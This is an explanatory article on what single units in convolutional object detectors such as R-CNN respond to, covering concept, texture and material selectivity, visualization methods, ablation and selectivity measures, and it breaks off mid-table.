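# What single units in convolutional object detectors respond to: semantic concepts, textures and materials

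## What a unit is and what it means for it to be selective

An object detector is a program that finds and names the things in a photograph. It takes in an image and outputs a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "dog" or "bus" and a number for how confident the program is. In the years after 2013, the leading detectors were built on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a long series of numerical filters. The filters are set by training, in which a computer gradually adjusts millions of numbers until the network's answers match the labels that people have given to a large collection of images. Because nobody chooses these numbers by hand, there is no explanation of what each one is for.

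In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) introduced the detector R-CNN and looked at what made individual filters in it respond. Some of the filters they picked responded to people or text, others to dot arrays or glints on shiny surfaces. They wrote in a caption that some units are "aligned to concepts", while others "capture texture and material properties". If this is right, it bears on whether a trained network stores visual information in single filters that each stand for something nameable, in many filters that represent something only in combination, or in a mixture of the two.

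### From pixels to units

R-CNN uses AlexNet, a network design that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) to sort photographs into 1000 categories. A separate algorithm proposes about 2000 regions in each photograph that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227×227 pixels and runs it through the network.

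A filter in AlexNet's first layer is a grid of weights 11 pixels on a side. The network places the grid over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that spot, which is high when the patch of image resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the grid four pixels along and repeats the calculation. The grid fits in 55 positions across and 55 down, so each filter produces 55×55 activations, which make up its activation map. The first layer has 96 filters, most of which respond to edges at some angle or contrasts between colours.

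Filters in the second layer run over those maps instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges and colours, and each later layer builds on the one before it. The fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 filters. In any convolutional layer, a filter together with its map is called a channel or a unit, and it has the same weights at every position in the image. A unit "fires" on a region when its activation there is high.

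Some layers are followed by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map. This makes the network somewhat less sensitive to small shifts in a pattern, with some loss of precision about where the pattern was. Pooling after the fifth layer shrinks each map from 13×13 to 6×6, leaving 256 channels with 36 positions each, or 9216 numbers. Papers are inconsistent about whether a unit is a channel or a single position in it. Girshick and colleagues use the word for a single position when they describe how much of the image it covers, but they count 256 "functionally unique" units because the 36 positions of a channel share their weights.

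An activation's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow with depth because each layer takes input from a neighbourhood of the layer below. In AlexNet, they measure 19 pixels on a side after the first pooling step, 67 after the second and 195 after the last. A pooled fifth-layer unit can therefore draw on about three quarters of the 227×227 image at each position, or less near the edges, where the receptive field extends past the image.

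In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured how much of the theoretical receptive field units actually use. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly, made about 5000 copies of each with a small random patch covering a different spot, and recorded how much the activation changed. For pooled fifth-layer units, the region that mattered averaged about 70 pixels on a side, or roughly a tenth of the image. A unit that fires on photographs of people may therefore be responding only to the face.

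The fully connected layers come after the fifth layer and have no spatial positions. Each of the 4096 units in the first of these layers computes a weighted sum of all 9216 numbers, and a second layer of 4096 units does the same with the results. In the original AlexNet, a final layer turns these into 1000 category scores. R-CNN drops that final layer at test time and feeds the 4096 numbers to simple classifiers, one for each kind of object. The convolutional layers, which most unit studies examine, contain about 6 per cent of the network's weights.

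### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Drawing boxes around objects is slow, and in 2013 there were too few boxed images to train a network of this size from scratch. Girshick and colleagues therefore started with ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, using their category labels but no boxes. Training first on a large related task like this is called pre-training. They then replaced the 1000-way output with a 21-way output, for the twenty object classes of the PASCAL VOC detection benchmark plus "background", and continued training on regions cut from the benchmark's images. This second stage is called fine-tuning. They began it at a tenth of the initial pre-training learning rate so that the new task would adjust the old weights without erasing them.

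Fine-tuning improved the upper layers more than the fifth layer. Mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100 explained below, rose from 44.7 to 54.2 for features from the last fully connected layer, but only from 44.2 to 47.3 for features from the pooled fifth layer. Girshick and colleagues took this to mean that the fifth layer's features were already general and that most of the gain came from learning how to combine them. If so, a detector's fifth-layer units were learned largely from a classification task, and studies of classifiers are somewhat relevant to detectors. This evidence is indirect, though, because a layer's score can stay nearly level while individual units in it change.

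### Concepts, textures and materials

A semantic concept is an object, a part of an object, a scene, or text. A texture is a repeating local pattern, such as dots or stripes, regardless of which object it appears on. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), a paper on recognising trees from their bark, attributes a texture's identity to the statistics of fine, repeated structure rather than to coarse shape. A picture of stripes still looks striped after it is cut into tiles and shuffled, whereas a picture of a face no longer looks like a face. A material cue is a visual feature that indicates what a surface is made of, such as wood grain or a bright highlight on metal.

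The categories of concept, texture and material overlap. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) report a unit that human annotators labelled "windows" and an automatic procedure matched to "chequered". A façade full of windows is chequered, so neither label is wrong. Concept and material overlap in a marble statue. The guidance for judging images in *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) treats a marble figure in the shape of a person as a sculpture, because the shape points to one answer and the surface to another. Texture and material can also differ, as in a printed cloth, which is one material with several patterns on it. The selection method in *Fine-Grained Spatially Varying Material Selection in Images* (2025) therefore works at two levels, selecting a textured area or a subtexture within it.

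Fur sits on every border at once. It is a texture because the hairs repeat, a material because a coat consists of it, and part of a dog when it is on a dog. No amount of staring at dog photographs will settle which of these a "fur unit" responds to. Contrasts might. A unit that also fires on a fur rug is not tracking dogs, and one that fires on a pencil drawing of short parallel strokes is probably not tracking the material either. Texture can still be strong evidence for an object. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a network a patch of elephant skin with no elephant shape in it, and the network's output was "Indian elephant" at 81.4 per cent. (Their broader claim about texture is in dispute, as the title of *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) makes plain.)

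Terminology also affects the counts. Bau and colleagues use "semantic concepts" for everything in their labelled collection, including 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Counts that follow their scheme have to be broken down by category before they can be used to compare concepts with textures. For example, a table in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) lists 833 concept detectors among the single units of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Of these, 154 match textures and 2 match materials, which leaves 677 for objects, parts and scenes. In Zhou and colleagues' results, textures can't be separated from materials, because annotators sorted units into six groups, one of which was "materials and textures".

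### How selective is selective?

A unit is selective to the extent that its response separates one kind of input from all others. Different measures of selectivity can give very different results. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) scored about 5,200 AlexNet units by several measures, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

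Take one of their units, from the first fully connected layer. Of the 60 photographs that excited it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. Another common index compares the average response to one class, μ<sub>A</sub>, with the average response to everything else, μ<sub>¬A</sub>:

(μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>¬A</sub>) / (μ<sub>A</sub> + μ<sub>¬A</sub>)

The butterfly unit scored 0.92 on this measure, which means that its average response to Monarchs was more than twenty times its average response to the rest. But the collection contained 1241 Monarchs, and the list of 60 left out 1182 of them. Those were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 produced an activation of exactly zero.

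Gale and colleagues add that at the threshold which best balances hits against false alarms, over 99 per cent of the photographs above it showed something other than a Monarch. This is less damning than it sounds, because Monarchs made up only about one photograph in 580, and even a decent test for something so rare will produce mostly false alarms. A stricter and more telling measure is the share of a class's images that rank above every image from outside the class. The best unit they found, again for Monarchs, scored 8 per cent, so none separated its class completely.

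The term "object detector" has misled many readers. In the title of Zhou and colleagues' paper, it refers to single units, rather than detection networks. These units are inside a network that classifies scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries, and that was trained without boxes or object labels. Girshick and colleagues similarly describe inspecting a unit by using it "as if it were an object detector". Gale and colleagues object to the label because a detector ought to catch most of its targets without constant false alarms, though they grant that where to draw the line is a matter of words. "Object unit" is a safer name for a unit that responds to one kind of object, and it leaves "object detector" for a network that outputs labelled boxes.

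### Scoring a detector

A detection network must locate an object as well as name it. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, who ran the PASCAL VOC benchmark, give their rule for judging location in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. They divide the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two boxes cover. This ratio, called the intersection over union (IoU), must exceed 0.5.

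Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the detection counts as correct. If the box is 40 pixels off, they share 6,000 pixels and cover 14,000. The IoU falls to 0.43 and the detection counts as wrong, even though the box contains more than half of the object. Duplicates also count as errors, so five boxes on one dog make one correct detection and four false ones.

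Studies of single units use the same ratio to compare the area where a unit fires with the pixels that people have labelled, but with a much lower threshold for a match. Bau and colleagues accept any value above 0.04.

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's ranked list of boxes for one class. Precision is the share of those boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector has found. For example, the test images might contain four dogs, and the detector might output five boxes, ranked from most to least confident.

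| Box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each dog accounts for a quarter of the recall. For each quarter, we take the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher, which is 1.00 for the first dog, 0.75 for the second and third, and 0 for the dog it missed. AP is 0.25 × (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.625, or 62.5 on the usual scale. Padilla, Netto and da Silva warn in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* that an older variant, which samples the curve at eleven fixed recall levels, gives different values; here it would give 61.4.

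The mean of AP over all classes is called mAP. It can hide large differences between classes. R-CNN's best mAP on the 2010 benchmark was 53.7, but its AP was 71.8 for aeroplanes and 27.9 for chairs. One can compute AP for anything that ranks images by a number, including a single unit.

### Three questions about one unit

Researchers use top-ranked images and labels to investigate what drives a unit. These describe the unit's behaviour but do not show what the rest of the network does with its output.

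Ablation tests how much a network's output depends on a unit by removing the unit, or some of the information it carries, and measuring how the output changes. A unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the size of that change. Zhou and colleagues found 15 dog units among the 256 in the pooled fifth layer of their ImageNet network. Removing one might change the output very little because the other fourteen remain, while removing a unit that nobody can label might change it more.

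A single unit may not be the right thing to study, because the layers above the fifth use weighted sums over every channel, so training need not give each concept its own channel. Bau and colleagues show algebraically that if a rotation mixes the 256 channels into 256 new ones and the next layer first undoes it, the network's output does not change. Good performance therefore cannot show that the original channels are special, and a separate experiment is needed to find out whether they are. Girshick and colleagues guessed from visualizations of a sample of the 256 units that a small number are tuned to object classes, while shape, texture, colour and material are each spread across many units.

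## R-CNN: six units shown by their top-scoring regions

To guess what a unit responds to, Girshick and colleagues ran millions of image regions through their network and looked at the few that activated the unit most. Researchers still use such pictures as a first step in describing a unit. The pictures make it easy to name a unit, and researchers now have a fair amount of evidence on how far to trust those names.

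### How R-CNN scores a region

The regions come from selective search, an algorithm that proposes them without regard to class. R-CNN adds a little of the surrounding image to each region before warping it to fit the network. The classifier for each class is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which scores a region by multiplying the network's 4096 features by learned weights and adding up the products. Neighbouring proposals often cover the same object, so the last step, non-maximum suppression, goes down the ranked list for each class and discards any region that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one it has already kept.

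The warp does not preserve a region's proportions. A tall, narrow region around a standing person becomes a square, and the person in it looks short and wide. Round dots can become ovals. The units in R-CNN respond to these distorted images.

### Ranking ten million regions

To visualise a unit, Girshick and colleagues used its activation in place of the SVM's score. They worked with pool5, the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer, in a network they had fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC 2007. A unit here is one position in one channel, and it can stand for the whole channel because all positions in a channel share the same weights.

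Girshick et al. computed each unit's activation on every proposed region in the 4952 VOC 2007 test images, about 10 million regions at 2000 per image. They sorted the regions from highest to lowest activation and applied non-maximum suppression so that near-identical boxes around one object, such as a dog, could not fill the display. They showed the top 16 regions in a row, with the unit's receptive field outlined in white and the activation value inside it.

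None of these images was used for fine-tuning. Girshick and colleagues also checked for overlap with ImageNet, the source of the pre-training photographs, and found near-duplicates of only 38 test images. The top regions are therefore unlikely to come from photographs that the network had memorised.

The R-CNN paper shows the 16 regions separately instead of averaging them, to reveal a unit's different "visual modes" and the variations that leave its response high. An average would hide both. If half the regions show dog faces and the other half show rows of dots, their average is a smear that resembles neither. If a unit responds to people in many poses, the average is an upright blob, and the viewer can't tell that pose has little effect on the unit's response.

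The row shows only 16 of the 10 million regions, or one in 625,000. A selection of top-scoring regions tends to make a unit look more selective than it is.

### The six units

Girshick and colleagues describe the six units twice, once in the caption under the pictures and once in the body of the paper. The two descriptions differ. (The body gives no row number for the unit that fires on human faces or the one that fires on triangular structures, but by elimination they are the first and the fifth.)

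| Row | Caption | Body of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | people, as a concept | human faces |
| 2 | dot arrays, as texture or material | dog faces and dot arrays |
| 3 | no description | red blobs |
| 4 | text, as a concept | text, as an abstract pattern |
| 5 | no description | triangular structures with windows |
| 6 | specular reflections, as texture or material | no description |

The second row matters most. In the caption it is the leading example of a unit that captures texture, but according to the body text it also fires on dog faces, which are parts of objects. It would count as a texture unit based on the caption alone, but the description in the body requires a category for units that do two things. Sixteen photographs aren't enough to tell whether the unit responds to two dark eyes and a nose as just another array of dots or combines two unrelated patterns.

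The other rows are also harder to classify than the caption suggests. "People" and "human faces" differ in meaning, and a receptive field outline that covers most of a person is compatible with either. Text is described once as a concept and once as an abstract pattern. A red blob is a colour and a rough shape, so it belongs with neither the concepts nor the textures. Triangular structures with windows might be gabled houses or any triangles with dark rectangles in them.

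A unit that responds to specular reflections, the highlights on shiny surfaces, may be detecting a material cue or just a small bright patch on a darker background. Its response to a white sticker on a matt box would help distinguish the two, but the top-scoring regions would include such an image only by chance.

An appendix to the paper shows 20 more pool5 units with 24 regions each. Girshick and colleagues label these units by their coordinates in the layer and do not name what they respond to. They also do not explain how they chose the 20. The paper therefore shows at most 26 of the 256 channels.

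The R-CNN paper says the six units were selected "to show a representative sample of what the network learns". They may be representative, but six units picked by eye can't tell us what proportion of the layer's units respond to concepts. Even if the six had been drawn at random and exactly two, people and text, were concept units, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of concept units in the layer would run from about 4 to 78 per cent.

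The pictures give some support to the first half of Girshick and colleagues' conclusion, that a few units are tuned to object classes. One row is filled with people, which shows that at least one unit is strongly selective for them. The pictures give much less support to the second half, that the network has a distributed code for shape, texture, colour and material, because pictures of individual units cannot show whether many units work in combination.

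### Removing layers

The paper also contains an ablation study, which removes whole layers rather than single units. Girshick and colleagues trained the SVMs on the output of pool5, the first fully connected layer (fc6) or the second (fc7), and discarded everything above the chosen layer. They did this with the ImageNet network before and after fine-tuning, and scored each version by mAP on the VOC 2007 test images.

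| Features from | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 44.2 | 47.3 | 3.1 |
| fc6 | 46.2 | 53.1 | 6.9 |
| fc7 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 9.5 |

Before fine-tuning, removing fc7 raises mAP by 1.5 points and eliminates 16.8 million weights, or 29 per cent of the network. With fc6 also removed, only the convolutional layers remain, and mAP is 44.2, about ten points above the 33.7 of a leading older detector built on hand-designed edge features. After fine-tuning, the upper layers improve accuracy much more, and a detector that stops at pool5 scores 6.9 points lower than the full network.

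These scores are reasonable evidence for Girshick and colleagues' view that pool5 features are general and that fine-tuning mostly improves how the upper layers combine them. However, fine-tuning also raised the fifth layer's scores by an average of 3.1 points. The change varied by class: chairs rose from 18.3 to 26.7, while dining tables fell slightly, from 44.3 to 43.4.

We can't learn about a particular unit from any of these scores. An SVM trained on pool5 takes a weighted sum of all 9216 numbers, so its AP for dogs could depend almost entirely on one channel that fires on dog faces, or on small contributions from two hundred channels that don't match any concept we could name. Either could produce the 40.8 AP that pool5 scored on dogs before fine-tuning. One would have to remove channels to tell the two cases apart.

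### Deconvolution

A cropped region shows everything a unit could have responded to, so the viewer has to guess which part mattered. Zeiler and Fergus offered a way to narrow this down in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), and Girshick and colleagues describe their method as complementary to it.

Deconvolution traces a single activation back to the pixels. It first sets every other activation in the layer to zero. Where the network pooled, it returns each value to the position that held the maximum, as recorded during the forward pass. It then replaces negative values with zero and applies the layer's own filters, flipped, to spread the signal over the layer below. It repeats these steps until it reaches the image. The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

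Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations in each of a random subset of channels and printed the plain crops alongside the projections. The nine crops for one fifth-layer channel seem to have little in common because the objects in the foreground are all different, but the projections highlight the grass behind them. A viewer who saw only the crops could easily conclude that the channel responds to nothing in particular, or that it responds to animals if several of the foreground objects happened to be animals.

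They checked the method by sliding a grey square over a few photographs. When the square covered the structure that appeared in the projection, the channel's activity dropped sharply. In the same test, the most active fifth-layer channel for a photograph of a car with writing on it responded to the writing, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to covering the wheel. In a photograph with several objects, the most active channel responded to faces, while the classifier's output depended on the dog. These are single examples, but they show that the most active channel in a layer need not be the one that most affects the classifier's output.

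A projection still depends on one photograph, since the recorded positions come from it, and a person still has to interpret the result. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes this as a major limitation of visualisation in general, because the interpretation is subjective and usually done by the people who invented the method. The same limitation applies to R-CNN's six rows.

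### Synthetic images

A third approach dispenses with photographs. Activation maximisation builds an image from scratch to excite the unit as much as possible. It usually starts with random noise. For each pixel, the program calculates how much the unit's activation would rise if that pixel changed slightly. It nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

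x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the nudge. The process climbs to a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different result.

An image generated from scratch has the advantage that it need not include things that merely accompany whatever activates the unit. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so it is hard to tell from the top-scoring regions whether a unit responds to eyes or to faces. A generated image might show only the eyes. Searching a collection of images also takes a lot of computation and can miss an informative one, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out.

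Optimisation without constraints often produces patterns that excite the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour smooth or natural-looking images. These help, but some of what the viewer sees then comes from the constraint. Zeiler and Fergus objected instead that a single best image does not show what can change without affecting the unit. For R-CNN's second row, a single optimised image might well show dots but no dogs.

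### Can people use the pictures?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could use synthetic images to predict the behaviour of channels in Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier. For years, the case for synthetic images had rested on how good they looked. Participants saw images that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

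Participants were right 82 per cent of the time when guided by synthetic images and 92 per cent of the time when guided by ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one image that strongly excited the unit, accuracy fell to 73 per cent for photographs and 65 per cent for synthetic images, which is an argument for showing 16 regions per unit, as R-CNN does.

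Participants in the experiment did slightly better on channels that researchers had chosen as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. R-CNN's six hand-picked units may therefore be no easier to interpret than the other 250. The experiment doesn't show whether the six are typical in what they respond to, which is what matters for counting how many units respond to concepts and how many to textures.

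The task was easy, however, because the new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range. A participant could succeed by matching general appearance, without knowing which feature the channel responded to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a more specific task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

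Without any guide images, people were right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because hiding the main object often reduces the unit's response. Synthetic images, which were supposed to isolate the cause of the response, raised this to 67 per cent. They had no measurable advantage over photographs, and neither kind helped much. For R-CNN, this means a viewer can probably recognise more regions like those in the first row, but has much weaker grounds for saying whether the unit responds to the face, the head and shoulders or the whole person.

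Performance also depends on using images from the very top of the ranking. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of task with 767 units from nine networks. People scored around 80 per cent with photographs, and did better with them than with synthetic images in every network where the study compared the two. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder by drawing the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance.

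The 99th percentile is still very high. Among R-CNN's 10 million regions, it would be the region ranked 100,000th. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the activations tapered off smoothly with no separate peak at the top, which counters the objection that the harder task is unfair because a unit could behave differently at its extreme. People who have studied the images that activate a unit most seem to know rather little about how it responds to images that activate it strongly but not maximally.

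### Do synthetic images excite a unit in the normal way?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied how synthetic images activate units inside the network, without using human viewers. They chose output units of Inception V1 because the purpose of these units is known. The "cat" unit, for example, is supposed to respond to cats. If a synthetic cat image explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as a photograph of a cat does.

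They measured the similarity of activations in each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. Through about the first two thirds of the network, synthetic images scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat resembled a photographed cat no more than a photographed pizza would. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because synthetic images aren't expected to have realistic edges and colours, but the mismatch extended into layers that researchers describe as responding to object parts. The test covers one network and one popular way of making the images, so it doesn't show that all synthetic images have this problem.

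Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images no longer reflect how it processes photographs. More generally, they proved that knowing which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values is not enough to predict its value for other inputs, or even to tell whether that value will be closer to the highest or the lowest, unless one already knows a lot about the function's form. The proof concerns exact extremes, but a row of 16 top regions has a similar problem because it samples only one end of a unit's range.

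They advise using synthetic images to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other evidence, such as photographs from a dataset. That also seems right for R-CNN's pictures, which are a good source of hypotheses about units, such as "this unit captures material."

### Newer pictures

More recent methods generate images that look more like photographs. For a unit inside the network, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects the image patches that excite it most and generates an image whose activations in the earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the patches, rather than one that maximises the unit's activation. It also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the unit. This reduces the influence of irrelevant features such as grass, which may appear in most photographs of birds without contributing to a unit that responds to beaks.

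VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those from MACO, an earlier method. When Görgün and colleagues generated images for the output classes of ResNet-50, a separate image classifier named the right class for 67 per cent of VITAL's images and 13 per cent of MACO's, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also gave VITAL's images of inner units far more high ratings than MACO's. But these ratings measured how closely an image resembled the patches that excite the unit most, and VITAL builds its images from such patches. A good score is therefore partly a result of the design and only weak evidence that the image isolates what drives the unit.

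Girshick and colleagues also hoped that top regions would reveal a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that leave its response the same. A row of regions can show some of these by chance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) argues that a unit's most exciting images are insufficient for this and proposes searching for the invariances directly. The method changes an image as much as possible, measured in the pixels or in an earlier layer, while keeping the unit's activation steady. Maximizing the change in pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, whereas maximizing it in middle and late layers mainly altered texture and pose. This tests a supposed texture unit better than another row of photographs would, because the label is wrong if the texture can change a great deal and the activation stays the same.

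Ranked lists are still in use. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the different things that one unit responds to, begins by collecting the strongest activations from a dataset, much as R-CNN did. The paper gives the example of a unit that might respond to dogs, violins and oceans. A longer list includes weaker activations and may reveal more of what the unit responds to. If R-CNN's second unit had a third preference that first appeared at rank 17, the published row would not show it.

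## Testing R-CNN's units for class selectivity

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) measured how units respond across their whole range of activations, not only at the highest ones. Girshick and Malik had both worked on R-CNN, and the study used its network design and training procedure.

### Ten cats at the top

A unit is not necessarily a cat unit just because the ten images that activate it most strongly all show cats. Agrawal and colleagues point out that these images don't show how the unit responds to other cats. The VOC 2007 test images contain 358 cats, so the top ten leave out 348. The unit might respond only to ginger cats seen from the front.

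They make the claim testable by borrowing a term from neuroscience. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. They define a grandmother unit for cats as one that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else. If we rank images by the unit's activation, firing on all cats gives high recall and firing on nothing else gives high precision, so a grandmother unit must have a high average precision (AP).

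A test of whether a unit responds to one class and nothing else covers only the images used. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) discusses a neuron in a patient that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters showed the patient only about 100 images, and by one estimate 50 to 150 others would also have activated the neuron. Researchers can show a network far more images, but they still have to choose which ones.

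Later work supports the objection to top examples. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces an automatic method for describing units in words, checks its descriptions of the most interpretable units in two image classifiers. The descriptions fitted images from the top 0.1 per cent of a unit's activations fairly well, but images from the top 1 and 5 per cent began to differ considerably from them. Descriptions of colours and other low-level features held up better than those of higher-level concepts. If textures behave like colours here, lists of top regions exaggerate the selectivity of R-CNN's concept units more than that of its texture units. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) also describes a model whose known bias was visible in examples from the middle of the activation range but not in the strongest ones.

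*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that a score based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly can't show when a label is too broad. In the paper's example, a unit fires on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" is the right label, but "animal" also fits every image that makes the unit fire, so both get a perfect score.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scoring methods on real units. They doubled the set of images that carried the correct label by adding random images, which should lower a sound score. The score based on top images fell for none of the units, whereas AP as Agrawal and colleagues compute it fell for 96 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues still rate this form of AP as borderline, because it narrowly failed a simulated version of the test. It failed only on perfectly balanced data, in which half of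 the images show the concept, and no VOC class is that common.

### Class entropy

Agrawal and colleagues used a second measure, class entropy, to compare layers and see what fine-tuning changes. They computed it on the boxes people had drawn around objects in VOC, rather than on whole photographs, so that a unit's response would come from the object and not its usual background.

For one unit, they choose a threshold and collect every activation at or above it. Each activation comes from a box with a class label, so they can work out the share p<sub>c</sub> that belongs to each class c. The entropy of these shares, in bits, is

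H = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>c</sub>

A lower H means a more selective unit. Suppose ten activations pass the threshold, eight from dogs and two from cats. Then H = −(0.8 log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 + 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2) = 0.72 bits. If all ten came from dogs, H would be 0. H reaches its maximum, log<sub>2</sub> 20 = 4.32 bits, when activations are spread evenly over all 20 VOC classes.

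A unit that fires regardless of class would not reach 4.32 bits, because the classes differ greatly in size. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, reports 4,528 people but only 263 boats among the 12,032 objects in the test images. A unit that fired equally on all these objects would score about 3.5 bits.

Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so Agrawal and colleagues calculate the entropy at every threshold and use the area under the resulting curve. This distinguishes a cat detector from a unit whose strongest responses are all to cats but whose weaker ones are to everything. The second unit's entropy is zero at the highest thresholds and rises as the threshold falls, so its area is large. Entropy doesn't account for the objects a unit misses, however. A unit that fired on one dog in a hundred and on nothing else would have an entropy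 of zero at every threshold above zero, but its AP would be low because it would miss most dogs.

Selectivity rose from the first layer to the seventh, both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for detection clearly changed selectivity only in the two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. Among the most selective tenth of units, the average area fell by 6.5 per cent in fc6 and 5.2 per cent in fc7, but by only 1.0 per cent in the fifth convolutional layer.

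The result for the fifth layer, which contains the units in R-CNN's pictures, depends on the measure, though. In a supplement, Agrawal and colleagues repeat the calculation using only each channel's highest activation in a box, instead of all 36 positions. The fall in the fifth layer is then 4.9 per cent, almost as large as in fc7. When they weight each label by the size of the activation, the fall is 5.8 per cent, against 9.6 in fc6 and 20.6 in fc7. The first four layers hardly change on any of the three measures, so fine-tuning seems to have changed selectivity in the top two layers but not in the first four.

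Fine-tuning the convolutional layers seems to matter more when there is more training data. With about 13,000 training boxes, fine-tuning the whole network instead of only fc6 and fc7 raised mAP from 53.3 to 54.1. With about 37,000 boxes, it raised mAP from 56.0 to 59.2.

### Single units as classifiers

To test for grandmother units, Agrawal and colleagues treated each fifth-layer channel as one unit and took its highest activation in each box, which gave 256 numbers per box. For every class, they ranked the boxes by each unit's activation, computed the average precision, and plotted precision against recall for the five best units.

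For most classes, precision dropped sharply even at modest recall. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had units resembling grandmother cells. The paper doesn't say how high a unit's AP had to be to qualify, so the list depends on how the researchers read the curves.

A high AP is easier to reach for the more common of those four classes. A unit that ranked the boxes at random would have an AP roughly equal to the class's share of the objects, which is 38% for people, 10% for cars, and 3% each for cats and bicycles (there are 337 bicycles among the 12,032 objects).

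The test was also easier than detection, because the bicycle unit only had to distinguish bicycles from the other 19 classes. Most of the regions that R-CNN scores during detection contain no complete object. A unit that responded to any arrangement of thin metal bars might separate bicycles from sheep and sofas very well but also respond to railings.

This is compatible with Gale and colleagues' finding that no AlexNet unit separated its class completely. Complete separation means an AP of 100, and many of the ImageNet categories they used are much narrower than "cat" or "car".

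Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, have units that meet this strict standard. Gale and colleagues describe networks that learned units for single letters or words when they had to remember several words at once, but not when they handled one word at a time. One explanation is that distributed patterns for several words would blend together, whereas dedicated units stay distinct when active at the same time. An image classifier identifies only one image at a time, and R-CNN runs its network on one region at a time, so neither has to remember several items at once. Gale and colleagues caution that the difference between recurrent networks and image classifiers could also arise because the recurrent networks are much smaller.

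### How many units does a class need?

To find out how many units are needed to recognise a class, Agrawal and colleagues trained a linear SVM for each class on all 256 fifth-layer values. They ranked the units by the absolute value of their weights in that SVM, then trained new SVMs on the top unit alone, the top two, the top three, the top five and so on. For each class, they recorded how many units it took to reach 50 and 90 per cent of the AP obtained with all 256.

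| Class (after fine-tuning) | Units for 50% of full AP | Units for 90% of full AP |
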